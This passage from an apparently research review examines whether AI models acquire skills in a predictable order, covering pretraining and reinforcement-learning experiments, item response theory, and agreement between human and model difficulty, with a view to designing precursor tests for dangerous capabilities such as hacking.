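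The 2023 version also treats skills as independent, so it doesn't explain why one skill would require another. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) added prerequisites in *On the creation of narrow AI*. Their networks had four small odd-or-even problems, each covering 4 positions, and one large problem covering all 16. When the training data included all five, the networks learned the small problems first, and 27 out of 40 went on to learn the large one. When it had only the large problem, none of 40 networks learned it. In *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), a network similarly learned a four-position problem much sooner when it could build the answer from two smaller problems it was also learning. So easier skills can be necessary in practice for learning a harder one, though Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark call their task "fairly contrived".

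The difficulty is also unusual. A child who can count can tell whether an odd number of 16 lights are on. The problem is so hard to learn from examples because the networks must also work out which 16 of the 64 positions matter.

### How frequency can reverse the order

*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) combines frequency and prerequisites in one formula. In this formula, the time a network takes to learn a skill is proportional to κ/*p*, where *p* is the share of the training data that requires the skill and κ is how hard the skill is to learn given what the network has already learned.

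Suppose the easier skill has a κ of 4. The harder one has a κ of 12 if learned from scratch, or 3 once the network has the easier one. If both are equally common, with *p* set to 1 for convenience, the network learns the easier skill at time 4 and the harder one at time 7. If the harder skill is instead five times as common, learning it from scratch takes 12/5, or 2.4, so the network learns it before the easier skill.

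Minniti and colleagues trained networks on odd-or-even tasks in which each "child" task combined the answer to a "parent" task with a further calculation. When the child tasks were 1.1 times as common as their parents, the networks learned the parents first. When they were 5 times as common, the networks learned most of the children first. Only the proportions in the data changed. This is the clearest evidence in this line of work that training can produce a real inversion, with a harder task learned before the easier one it builds on, and it doesn't depend on noisy tests or badly matched items. However, it comes from three runs per setting on artificial tasks, and Minniti and colleagues have not tested their theory on natural language or large models.

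The order in which a model learns two skills therefore depends partly on its training data. If a developer adds thousands of complete worked examples of network attacks and very few beginner exercises, the formula does not guarantee that the model will learn the exercises first.

### Changing what the model sees first

Two experiments changed the early training data of language models. Cheng and colleagues trained 254-million-parameter models on about 100 billion tokens of web text. One model trained on the web text from the start, and the others trained first on about 2.5 billion tokens of symbolic data (logical proofs, nested brackets or simple algorithms such as sorting).

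Beginning with proofs made learning much faster. The model that did so reached an average of 80% on the 17 tasks with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than the model that started from scratch. The order in which the models learned the tasks changed less, with a rank correlation of .80 between those two models on 14 tasks. Across all pairs of models, the correlation ranged from .56 to .90, on 10 to 15 tasks. It was lowest between the models that began with brackets and with proofs, which learned nearly a third of the pairs of tasks in opposite orders. There was only one full run of each kind, so it's impossible to say how much of these differences came from the early data and how much from chance.

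In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained models of 14 million to 410 million parameters on 300 billion tokens each, changing only the order of the data. They sorted the text by word frequency, by the age at which people learn the words or by the variety of verbs. In a statistical analysis of the models' weights, they found the same sequence of five broad phases whether or not they had sorted the text. Sorting mainly changed how long a model spent in each phase. This suggests that the general course of training doesn't depend much on data order, but a phase is a pattern in the weights, and a model could learn any number of skills in any order within it.

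The data a model sees early in pretraining seems to affect how fast it learns skills more than the order in which it learns them, at least in small models. But if a model learns everything faster, testers have less time between the precursor skill and the target capability.

### Forecasting a skill within one training run

Researchers might also predict when a particular run will produce a particular skill. As a step toward this, Liu and colleagues recorded the model's internal activity just before it gave a correct answer on each task. Tasks with similar activity had similar learning curves. The researchers could reconstruct the curve of a composite task from the curves of other tasks, explaining 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model.

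This method wouldn't work as an early warning because it needs correct answers to the task whose curve it predicts, and so requires a model that can already do that task. It also relies on the other composite tasks. When Liu and colleagues used only the simple tasks, the average error grew by 13.5 percentage points, so a model's progress on simple skills is not enough to predict when it will combine them.

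*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, the source of the 1.11 to 1.36 ratio between warning and capability, forecast a skill called *induction* before it appeared. If a text has mentioned "Ms Okafor" once, a model with this skill will predict "Okafor" after the next "Ms". The skill depends on a component called a previous-token head, which looks back one token, so that component's appearance can serve as a warning. In 30 small models that differed only in their random starting points, induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The warning came a median of 975 steps earlier, and the order in which it appeared across the runs almost perfectly matched the order in which induction did, with a correlation of .977.

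More ordinary signals did worse. The model's overall prediction error ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of notice. Small early improvements in the skill itself did not predict its timing (a correlation of −.03). This weakens the case for the usual precursor tests, which measure behaviour and not the model's internals.

The forecasts were also accurate in blind tests, in which the rule was fixed before the new runs began. The predicted interval contained the true time in 10 out of 10 runs with a wider model, 9 out of 10 with a different artificial language and, after a revision, 5 out of 5 with a new learning rate. But in a language where looking back one token is useful for other reasons, the same component appeared in all 10 runs that could not learn induction. So even a true prerequisite can be a poor warning sign if it also helps models with other tasks.

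In seven public Pythia and OLMo models, induction never appeared before the previous-token head. After 1 billion training tokens, OLMo-2 had the head but not induction. The Pythia models all acquired induction at about 2.1 billion tokens. In a study with checkpoints 20 billion tokens apart, the earliest skills would therefore seem to appear together.

Induction is an unusually well-understood skill, and for most dangerous capabilities nobody knows of an internal component that must form first. Frontier developers also usually have a single training run, with no comparison runs in which the capability is blocked, so they can't measure the rate of false alarms. A forecast in training steps holds only for one training recipe. Halving the learning rate made the gap 2.27 times as long. The ratio was more stable, but nobody has yet explained why it has the value it does or shown whether another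 skill would have the same one.

### From plurals to network attacks

Most of this evidence comes from string and grammar tasks, in models far weaker than the ones testers worry about. It probably carries over best to skills that models learn at very different points in training. Models from different developers, trained on different data, all learn to copy text long before they can do multi-step arithmetic, and larger models are unlikely to reverse this order. But testers need a precursor that models learn shortly before the target skill, and the order is most likely to vary between models when they learn two skills close together.

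The word tasks may understate how consistently models learn components before composites, because most of the composites have only two steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will get both right 81% of the time, so the composite passes the 80% mark soon after its components do, and a little noise can reverse their measured order. If all 32 steps of AISI's simulated attack are required, a model would need about 98% reliability per step to complete it half the time, so success on the whole attack would lag much further behind success on the individual steps. An agent that can notice a failed step and try again needs less reliability per step, which shortens the lag, and it may be able to bypass some steps, like the locksmithing in the vault example.

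After pretraining, developers also use reinforcement learning, in which they choose which tasks a model practises and how often. The relative frequency of tasks reversed the order of learning in the experiment by Minniti and colleagues.

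## Reinforcement learning aimed at one domain

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a computer program checks the model's answers. It suits any task with a checkable result, such as a maths problem with a known answer or code that must pass a set of tests. A developer can use it to train a model on thousands of hard problems in one field without training it on easier, related skills.

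The model makes several attempts at the same problem, often 8 or 16. The checker scores each attempt 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if wrong. In a widely used method called GRPO, the training program then subtracts the group's average from each score. If two attempts out of eight are right, the average is 0.25, so the right attempts get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. The program adjusts the model's parameters to make the attempts with positive scores more likely and the others less likely, then moves on to new problems.

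If all eight attempts at a problem fail, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time will get at least one right answer in 57% of groups of eight, but a model that solves it 0.1% of the time will do so in fewer than 1% of groups. The method therefore works best on problems the model can already solve occasionally, whether or not people find them hard.

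Reinforcement learning also depends on having a way to check the results. A program can easily check whether an attack on a piece of software worked, because the attacker either obtained a secret file or didn't, but it can't easily check whether a model has explained the flaw clearly to the software's owner. Many people would find the explanation easier than the attack. If the developer rewards only the attack, the model could become good at it while its explanations stay poor.

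This is less of a problem for capture-the-flag challenges, because the flag makes them easy to check and developers can train on them too. In biology, the multiple-choice precursor tests are easier to check than the laboratory work they stand in for, so training in biology would tend to raise the precursor first, possibly long before the target.

### Making existing abilities more reliable

Researchers disagree about whether this training gives models new abilities. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the training mostly makes models more reliable at what they can already do. The paper compares models before and after training using *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

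Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems. With 128 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both. Training then raises its chance on one problem to 90% and lowers it to zero on the other. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 5% to 45%, but with 128 attempts at each problem it now solves only one of them.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in maths, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one maths benchmark, the share of problems a 32-billion-parameter model solved with 128 attempts was about 9 percentage points higher before the training than after it. In another run, the success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts fell.

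Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the original models' success. The researchers read one original model's solutions to the hardest school-level maths problems it had solved, and found valid reasoning for 24 out of 25. Six training algorithms gave similar results. *Distillation*, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked solutions, did extend the range of problems a model could solve. It could therefore introduce a hard skill that the model would never have found by itself.

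A small test in *What Broke & Why* (2026) showed the same crossover. Reinforcement learning raised the score of Qwen3-14B, a Chinese open-weight model, by 2.1 points with one attempt and by about 4.8 points with 4 to 16 attempts, but the original model solved more problems with 64 attempts. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports more mixed results. After training, the model could solve some problems that the original had failed 256 times, but it could no longer solve some that the original had solved. Later training also undid some of the gains.

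If Yue and colleagues are right, testers can find out which skills reinforcement learning might make reliable by giving the original model hundreds of attempts. But a model could still become reliable at the target before the precursor. Suppose a model starts with a 30% success rate on the precursor and 5% on the target, and the developer trains it only on the target until it reaches 90%. If the precursor stays at 30%, testers using a 50% pass mark will see an inversion, even though the original model was better at the precursor.

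### Building new skills from old ones

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by removing its vowels or doubling every character, and gave them meaningless names such as "func_16". They first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, all 25 functions one at a time. They then trained copies of the model on combinations of some functions and tested the copies on combinations of the others.

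| Second stage of training | Accuracy on two functions | Accuracy on three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near zero |
| Imitating correct solutions to pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

The copies that practised pairs with reinforcement learning also reached about 15% on four nested functions, which they had never seen in training. Allowing more attempts did not help the original model catch up on the hard problems. On five nested functions, its deficit grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. The deficit shrank on the easy problems, as Yue and colleagues had found. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the earlier study used problems on which the original models already did well given enough attempts, so training gave little incentive to learn anything new.

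The kinds of mistakes changed too. Before the model practised on pairs, its mistakes usually came from ignoring that there was more than one function or getting wrong how they fitted together. Afterwards, most were slips in applying a single function. This is good evidence that the model learned how to combine functions, at least on this artificial task.

The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy on puzzles with three numbers rose from about 17% to 35% after reinforcement learning on strings alone, but only if the researchers had already taught the model the basics of Countdown. A model that hadn't learned the basics failed completely.

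These results fit the ordering assumption but barely test it, because the researchers taught the single functions first. They say the component skills are sufficient for learning to combine them, but explicitly do not claim they are necessary. The results are less reassuring about the warning gap, because a model that already had the components went from almost no success on three-function problems to nearly 30% in one training run. A tester who knew only that the model had the components could not have predicted when this would happen.

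Other researchers have since found evidence that reinforcement learning can produce new skills. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports that a model trained with reinforcement learning solved problems that the original model rarely solved even with many more attempts. The setting was again artificial, so the researchers knew exactly what the model had seen in pretraining.

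### When practising the parts is enough

A model might become able to do a long task just because each step becomes more reliable. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on single operations in four invented algebra systems, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. Of the problems that the original models had failed in all 128 attempts, the trained models solved 22.6% at least one time in eight, and their average success rate on these was about 60%.

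Their explanation is that success rates multiply across the steps of a task, so a moderate gain on every step becomes a large gain on the whole task. Tracking the success rate on single steps would therefore warn a tester of a skill that seems to appear suddenly when only the whole task is measured. Recording only whether each step passed or failed would give much less warning.

But models that can do each step of a task reliably often still fail at the whole task. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained some models to make single changes to data structures, such as inserting a number into a list, and others to make sequences of changes. Training on single changes helped little with sequences, while training on sequences greatly improved performance on them and mostly preserved or improved performance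 on single changes. On the most complex tasks, all the models were nearly perfect at the individual steps, but the accuracy of those trained only on single steps soon fell to almost zero on the whole task as it grew longer.

*Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning extended a model's ability to chain problems together only if its earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part examples. Without them, the model made no progress on chains of three to five parts, even though it had the individual skills. *OMEGA* (2025) similarly found that models could become good at two separate maths skills and still fail almost every kind of problem that needed both.

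Wang and colleagues' models may have done better because their chains repeated one familiar kind of operation, leaving little to learn about combining steps. That can't be the whole explanation, since He and colleagues found only marginal gains even on chains of repeated insertions. Either way, a model can have all the component skills for a long time and still lack the target skill until a developer starts training it on the whole task. The length of the warning gap then depends on when that training starts, which steady progress on the components may not reveal.

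### Order within a training run

When training problems vary in difficulty, models tend to learn the easier ones first. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) studies this in a very small model that already performs each step perfectly and only has to learn to combine them. If difficulty increases smoothly, progress on easier problems makes slightly harder ones learnable. If there are large jumps in difficulty, the model's performance plateaus and then improves abruptly. So even when a model learns easier problems first, gaps in the difficulty of its training data could make the target capability appear suddenly.

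This order doesn't always follow the number of steps. Park, Kaur and Arora, in *How Does RL Induce Skill Composition?*, tracked how models learned the different shapes of solution in Countdown. The models learned shallow, balanced solutions, such as (a + b) × (c − d), before deep, lopsided ones. They kept struggling with solutions whose nested part was on the right, such as a − (b × (c + d)), even though the mirror-image solutions were equally deep. People probably wouldn't expect the side to matter much.

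Models also don't always need easy problems to learn a hard one. In *POPE* (2026), a model training on a single hard problem eventually solved it by chance and then improved quickly. Adding a closely related easy problem sped up learning slightly, but adding an unrelated one slowed it greatly. Training on hard problems alone can therefore teach a hard skill faster than training that includes easy ones, provided the model occasionally solves a hard problem by chance.

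### Losing easy skills while gaining hard ones

The closest controlled results to an inversion come from models that forget easier skills during training. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) first trained a network to recognise handwritten digits from uneven data. In their main setting, the rarest digit appeared about one-sixteenth as often as the most common. They then used reinforcement learning that emphasised the rare digits, which the network found hard. At first this increased the number of test images the network could recognise given several attempts, but with longer training it got steadily worse at the common digits and the gains began to disappear. They report a similar trade-off in language models, where hard problems did most to extend what a model could solve, but prolonged training on them made it forget how to solve easier ones.

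Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*. They pretrained a 107-million-parameter model on short, simple stories about people passing objects around, then used reinforcement learning on different mixtures of stories. Some questions required the model to work backwards to recover a missing event. When the reinforcement learning left out the simple stories from pretraining, the model could get worse at backward questions about similar stories. Across all the kinds of story left out of reinforcement learning, the decline was statistically significant for 6 of the 10 mixtures they checked.

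Wang and colleagues found that Llama and Gemma models lost their mastery of some single operations, even as their scores on other operations and on long chains improved. This mostly didn't happen with Qwen models. Success on a chain closely tracked the combined success rate on its steps, so the losses don't show that a model can complete a chain without being able to do its steps.

In all three studies, the models had the easier skills before reinforcement learning began. If a model then forgot an easy skill but kept a hard one, a test at the end would show an inversion, even though the model acquired the easy skill first. A developer who tested only the finished model might miss the warning that tests throughout training would have given, which is a good reason to keep the results from earlier checkpoints.

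### Hacking skill from general coding ability

Anthropic has said it did not explicitly train Claude Mythos Preview for hacking. It attributes the model's ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. This is plausible because, to exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how it behaves, write a program and fix it when it fails, all of which are ordinary coding skills.

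But training that was "not explicitly" aimed at hacking can still include material about it. Pretraining data includes a great deal of writing about security, and coding practice can include repairing security flaws. Anthropic's statement describes what the company was aiming for and doesn't show how much each kind of training contributed. The model's results also don't show an inversion, since it solved all of Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, and completed AISI's simulated attack.

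Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, provides a more direct comparison. Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training because it planned to release the weights, as Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports. The cuts covered both the text it learned from and the tasks it practised in reinforcement learning, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026). On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the results were:

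| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with the cyberattack material removed | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |

Removing the material doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, so the material clearly helped. But the filtered model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3, so most of that improvement evidently didn't depend on what Moonshot removed.

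That is not enough to show that a model can learn to hack from ordinary coding alone. K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training. If Moonshot filtered only the new training data, the model may have kept hacking knowledge from K3, and better coding skills may have helped it use that knowledge. The filter could also have missed relevant material, because material on attacking software is hard to separate from material on debugging it.

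Both cases suggest that a developer should test for hacking after any large improvement in coding, even if it never trained the model to hack. They also make it less likely that a model has to train on beginner hacking exercises before it can exploit real flaws. But an overall score of 81% doesn't show the order in which the model learned the exploits, so neither case is evidence that a model learned harder exploits before easier ones.

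Reinforcement learning in one domain could plausibly teach a model a harder skill before an easier one, but no controlled experiment seems to have demonstrated this. A direct test would start with a model that is unreliable at two tasks in the same field, reward only the harder one, and measure both with many attempts at every checkpoint. He and colleagues ran a similar test on tasks that contain the easier skill, and found that training on the full task generally preserved or improved the component skills. A model is more likely to learn the harder skill first when that skill doesn't require the easier one, just as a child can learn to subtract by counting up without ever learning to borrow.

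## Whether models and people find the same test items hard

Few developers publish checkpoints, so outsiders can rarely follow a model through its training. But thousands of finished models have answered the same test questions, or *items*, and their answers show which items weak models can solve and which only strong models can. If the order of difficulty is similar across models, testers can use it to choose precursor tasks. If people also find the same items hard, testers have some reason to trust human judgements of difficulty for tasks that no model has solved yet.

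### One difficulty scale for every test-taker

*Item response theory*, which exam designers have used for decades, is a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' abilities and items' difficulties together from a table of right and wrong answers. In the simplest version, the *Rasch model*, each test-taker has a single ability, θ, and each item has a single difficulty, β. The log-odds of a right answer (the natural logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one) equal θ − β, so the chance of a right answer is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − β)). A test-taker whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right.

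Here are two models and three items.

| | Item 1 (difficulty −1) | Item 2 (difficulty 1) | Item 3 (difficulty 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A (ability 0)** | 73% | 27% | 5% |
| **Model B (ability 2)** | 95% | 73% | 27% |

Model B does better on every item, but item 1 is the easiest and item 3 the hardest for both models. This order is the same for any value of θ, because every model's log-odds of success are 2 lower on item 2 than on item 1. If a model gets exactly one of those two items right, the odds that it was item 1 are e², or about 7.4 to 1, for both A and B. Researchers can therefore compare the difficulty of items without first knowing how able the models are.

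The Rasch model assumes that items have the same order of difficulty for every AI model, and it will impose a single order on any data. Suppose half of all AI models solve puzzle X 90% of the time and puzzle Y 10% of the time, and the other half do the reverse. Each puzzle has a 50% success rate overall, so the Rasch model gives them the same difficulty, even though they aren't equally hard for any AI model. A Rasch difficulty scale is therefore no evidence that the same items are hard for different AI models. Researchers have to check that separately, for example by fitting the scale to some AI models and testing it on others.

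A more flexible version multiplies θ − β by a *discrimination* parameter, which sets how sharply success on an item rises with ability. The easier of two items for weak models can then be the harder one for strong models. A further version adds a minimum success rate to account for lucky guesses. But all these versions put items in the same order of difficulty for any two models of equal ability, so none can represent two equally strong models with opposite strengths.

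### Agreement among models

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, showed 21 models exam questions with their answers and asked how hard students would find each one. The models' ratings had an average correlation of only .28 with real students' results. The ratings agreed more with one another, which they call a "machine consensus".

This doesn't show that models succeed and fail on the same items, because the ratings hardly predicted the models' own mistakes. When a model got one question wrong and another right, it had rated the one it missed as harder only 56% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) likewise found that models taking a graduate economics exam could pick out the very hardest tasks, but that their ratings barely tracked their success on the rest. Testers who want to know what models find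 hard therefore have to measure which items the models fail, rather than rely on ratings.

Tuck and Verma (2025) did measure it in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, using 58 Spelling Bee puzzles from the *New York Times*. The player gets seven letters and makes as many words as possible from them, always including one particular letter. The mean correlation between models' scores for whole puzzles was .457. If difficulties roughly follow a bell curve, two models put about two-thirds of the pairs of puzzles in the same order of difficulty, compared with half by chance.

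That is well below the .81 that Liu and colleagues found for the order in which models learn tasks during pretraining. But their tasks ranged from copying text to multi-step arithmetic, while the puzzles are all of one kind and presumably closer in difficulty. Arithmetic can be harder than copying for every model even when the harder of two similar puzzles differs from model to model.

Translating test items can change their order of difficulty even when the models stay the same. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave about 100 models, all under 20 billion parameters, maths problems in 11 languages and a general knowledge test in 7. They estimated item difficulty separately for each language. The mean correlation between languages was about .50 for maths and .52 for general knowledge under the Rasch model, and .48 and .47 when they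 added a discrimination parameter. For maths under the Rasch model, the correlation was .72 between German and Russian but only .19 between French and Telugu.

A typical maths problem's difficulty rank varied across languages with a standard deviation of 48.5 places out of 250, compared with about 72 if the order had been random in each language. Some problems' ranks barely changed, while others changed almost as much as possible. Dhar and colleagues traced the instability to particular problems, after allowing for some languages being harder overall.

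They also split the models into two groups and estimated difficulty from each group separately. Within a language, the two sets of estimates agreed strongly. So the order of difficulty for a given set of questions is largely the same across models, but it depends partly on the wording. This matters because testers use a precursor item to represent a skill. A maths problem needs the same arithmetic in Telugu as in French, yet it can be among the easier items in one language and the harder items in the other. Poor translations may explain some of these shifts.

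The largest test of agreement is *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025). They fitted the Rasch model to existing results from more than 4,000 models on each of six benchmarks, then sorted each benchmark's items into ten equal groups by difficulty. They then tested Qwen3 models, whose results were not used in the fitting, and found that accuracy fell consistently from the easiest group to the hardest.

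This is good evidence that a difficulty order taken from some models applies to others, at least on average, but weaker evidence that it applies to particular pairs of items. On the largest benchmark, each group holds about 1,200 questions, so a model's average accuracy can fall smoothly from group to group even if the order is reversed for many pairs of questions.

### Agreement between models and people

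Li and colleagues also gave their models the exam questions, fitted a Rasch model to the answers, and compared the resulting difficulty estimates with those from real students. In this table, "hard" and "easy" mean roughly the third of questions that were hardest for students and the third that were easiest.

| Exam | Correlation with student difficulty | All items that at least 90% of models solved | Hard items that at least 90% of models solved | Easy items that most models failed |
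|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | .13 | 75.6% | 70.4% | 0% |
| Cambridge English reading | .31 | 35.6% | 22.1% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | .30 | 45.5% | 25.5% | 0% |
| SAT maths | .39 | 54.6% | 32.2% | 1.3% |

The correlations are low, but they are weak evidence of inversions. At most two of the 21 models failed each of the easiest three-quarters of the medical exam questions, so the order among those questions depends on very few errors. Models also often solve questions that students find hard, but hardly any questions are easy for students and failed by most models. A model that solves every question has no inversions, however weakly its results correlate with those of students.

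The results count more heavily against the warning gap. If most models pass both the easy and the hard medical questions, a pass on the easy ones gives little advance warning that a model will pass the hard ones.

Some words in the Spelling Bee puzzles were easy for people but hard for models. Tuck and Verma list ten words that more than 80% of players found and that the models missed more than 92% of the time. They had success rates from 10,000 human players per puzzle, and the correlation between human and model difficulty for individual words ranged from .28 to .42, depending on the model.

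| Word | Players who found it | Model attempts that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| toon | 91.9% | 92.3% |
| data | 91.1% | 93.8% |
| papa | 88.8% | 95.7% |
| annotation | 86.1% | 96.6% |
| loll | 83.4% | 98.3% |

Weak models can't fully explain the miss rates. The rates cover 39 configurations, and 30 of these were versions of Qwen3 that found few words of any kind. The other nine were Claude and GPT configurations, and they also missed "data" most of the time. It was a valid answer in five puzzles, which gave the nine 45 chances to find it. All 39 configurations together found it only about 12 times, so the nine found it at most about 12 times, although the best of them found 68% of all valid words.

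Tuck and Verma hypothesize that the models tend to overlook words with unusual letter patterns, such as doubled consonants. People's results are also somewhat inflated, because players could use hints that listed the number of remaining words by first letter and length. The models certainly know the word "data" but fail to retrieve it under the puzzle's rules. A tester who used this puzzle to measure the models' vocabulary would therefore badly underestimate it.

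Models and people agree more closely about difficulty in mathematics. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) estimated the difficulty of the 500 problems in MATH-500 from the results of 140 models. People had already graded the problems from level 1 to level 5. The median difficulty for models generally rose with the human level, with exceptions at level 1 in geometry and level 3 in intermediate algebra. Difficulty for models also varied more within the higher levels, so the human grade was a weaker predictor for individual hard problems, where testers would most want to rely on it.

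Kordi and colleagues found much weaker agreement, including on maths, but they used different measures of human difficulty. In one set of maths problems, the number of reasoning steps had a correlation of .49 with model difficulty. In another, it was −.08, although the length of the answer reached .56. On a broad test of academic knowledge, most of the human measures had no correlation or a negative one. Some of these measures are poor guides to what people find hard, since a long question can be easy. Their results therefore count more strongly against convenient substitutes for human difficulty than against human difficulty itself. (How long a task takes people is another such measure, with its own evidence.)

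*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) measures human difficulty by how often expert markers disagreed with each other, which is closer to experts' actual experience. The meta-analysis covers 890 results from models marking schoolchildren's short answers to ten questions. Hardy found no relation between expert disagreement and how well models did, and some of the questions that people marked most consistently were among the hardest for models. With only ten questions, though, the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a moderate relation in either direction.

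Dutch word puzzles show how models can follow the human order of difficulty and still solve puzzles that people can't. Each puzzle in van Noord and Voors (2026), *The Shared Word*, has three clues to different meanings of one word. For example, the clues "football coach", "alcoholic drink" and "profession" lead to *advocaat*, which is the surname of a football coach, a kind of eggnog and the Dutch word for lawyer. Three people attempted each of the 200 test puzzles.

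| Model | No one solved it | One person did | Two did | All three did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.3% | 33.3% | 41.5% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.4% | 50.0% | 68.6% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 72.5% | 90.4% | 93.4% | 95.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, got 72.5% on the 43 puzzles that none of the three people solved. Like the other two models, it still did better on puzzles that more of the people solved. The pattern was less regular for some of the very small models in the study. Three attempts per puzzle are also only a rough measure of how hard it is for people. If 30% of Dutch speakers could solve a puzzle, all three people would still miss it about a third of the time.

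### Easy items that stronger models still miss

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, found that models had made progress on hard tasks without first becoming reliable at easy ones, contrary to what testers who rely on a precursor expect. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and text editing, with each item's difficulty set to match people's expectations. The models generally did worse on items people expected to be harder, but they also kept making mistakes on very easy ones.

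No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy, even at the lowest difficulty level. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on items of medium or high difficulty. It showed no clear gain on easy items, except for easy science questions, which it answered almost perfectly.

If testers set a stricter pass mark for the precursor than for the target, a model that still makes some mistakes on easy items may not trigger the warning, even though those items remain easier for it throughout.

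Newer models have closed much of this gap on ordinary test questions. On the Dutch puzzles that all three people solved, GPT-4.1 failed 21.1% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 4.7%. The newer model gained more percentage points on the puzzles that nobody solved (41 against 16), but it had more room to improve there. In log-odds, it gained about 1.7 on both of these groups and around 2 on the puzzles that only some of the people solved. These gains are close to what a Rasch model predicts when a single ability increases, and they don't suggest that progress on easy puzzles lagged behind progress on hard ones.

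Researchers who look for easy questions that strong models get wrong can still find them. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote 1,145 questions around plans that can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and added numbers to prompt a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 12 models, spotted the problem and declined to go along with the plan only 54.8% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 45.5% of the time.

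These rates don't show how often such mistakes happen in normal use, because the researchers revised the questions to make a strong model fail and kept the ones that did. The models also often had the knowledge they needed. Wu and colleagues took cases where a model had identified the problem but complied anyway, and found that it could often answer correctly when asked about the underlying fact without the misleading task. Changing the prompt also prevented many of the failures. So these are mostly elicitation failures, and a tester who took them as proof that a model lacks common sense would record a false inversion.

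### A ladder built from past models

Testers can rank tasks from easy to hard, using either human judgement or the results of past models, and track how far up the ranking each new model gets. The ranking that Kordi and colleagues fitted to the results of thousands of models also held for new models, even on benchmarks where most of the human measures of difficulty they tried had little or no relation to it. So even when models and people find different tasks hard, models may still acquire abilities in a consistent order that people are bad at guessing.

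That is a reason to choose precursors from model results where possible. If earlier models have consistently solved one security puzzle before another, that is better evidence about the next model than an expert's opinion about the order.

But a fitted ladder can't include a task that no model has solved. In the Rasch model, raising the difficulty of such a task always improves the fit, so the best estimate is infinite. Statistical software can return a finite estimate by assuming a spread of difficulties, but that estimate reflects little more than the assumption. Testers can conclude from the data only that the task is probably harder than the ones models have solved. Until a model first succeeds at a dangerous capability, testers therefore need human judgement, or an easier simulation, to estimate how far the capability lies above the top of the ladder.

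### Whether shared training data explains the agreement

Models may find the same items hard because developers train them on much the same text. If so, the order of difficulty could be different for a model with different training. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, models from different families gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions. The paper names overlapping training data as one possible cause but says its evidence can't identify the mechanism. A tempting wrong option in a multiple-choice question could also lead different models to the same wrong answer.

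The successful check on Qwen3 only partly answers this objection, because the public leaderboard that supplied the data already included earlier Qwen models. Many entries on such leaderboards are also fine-tuned versions of the same few open-weight models, so thousands of entries may represent only a small number of distinct training runs. The two groups of models that Dhar and colleagues compared probably had the same problem.

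Their translation results support the objection more directly. The problems' order of difficulty changed after translation, most of all for languages such as Swahili and Telugu, which are much rarer in typical training data than English or German. We would expect this if difficulty depends partly on how much relevant text a model has seen, but not if it depends only on the reasoning a problem requires.

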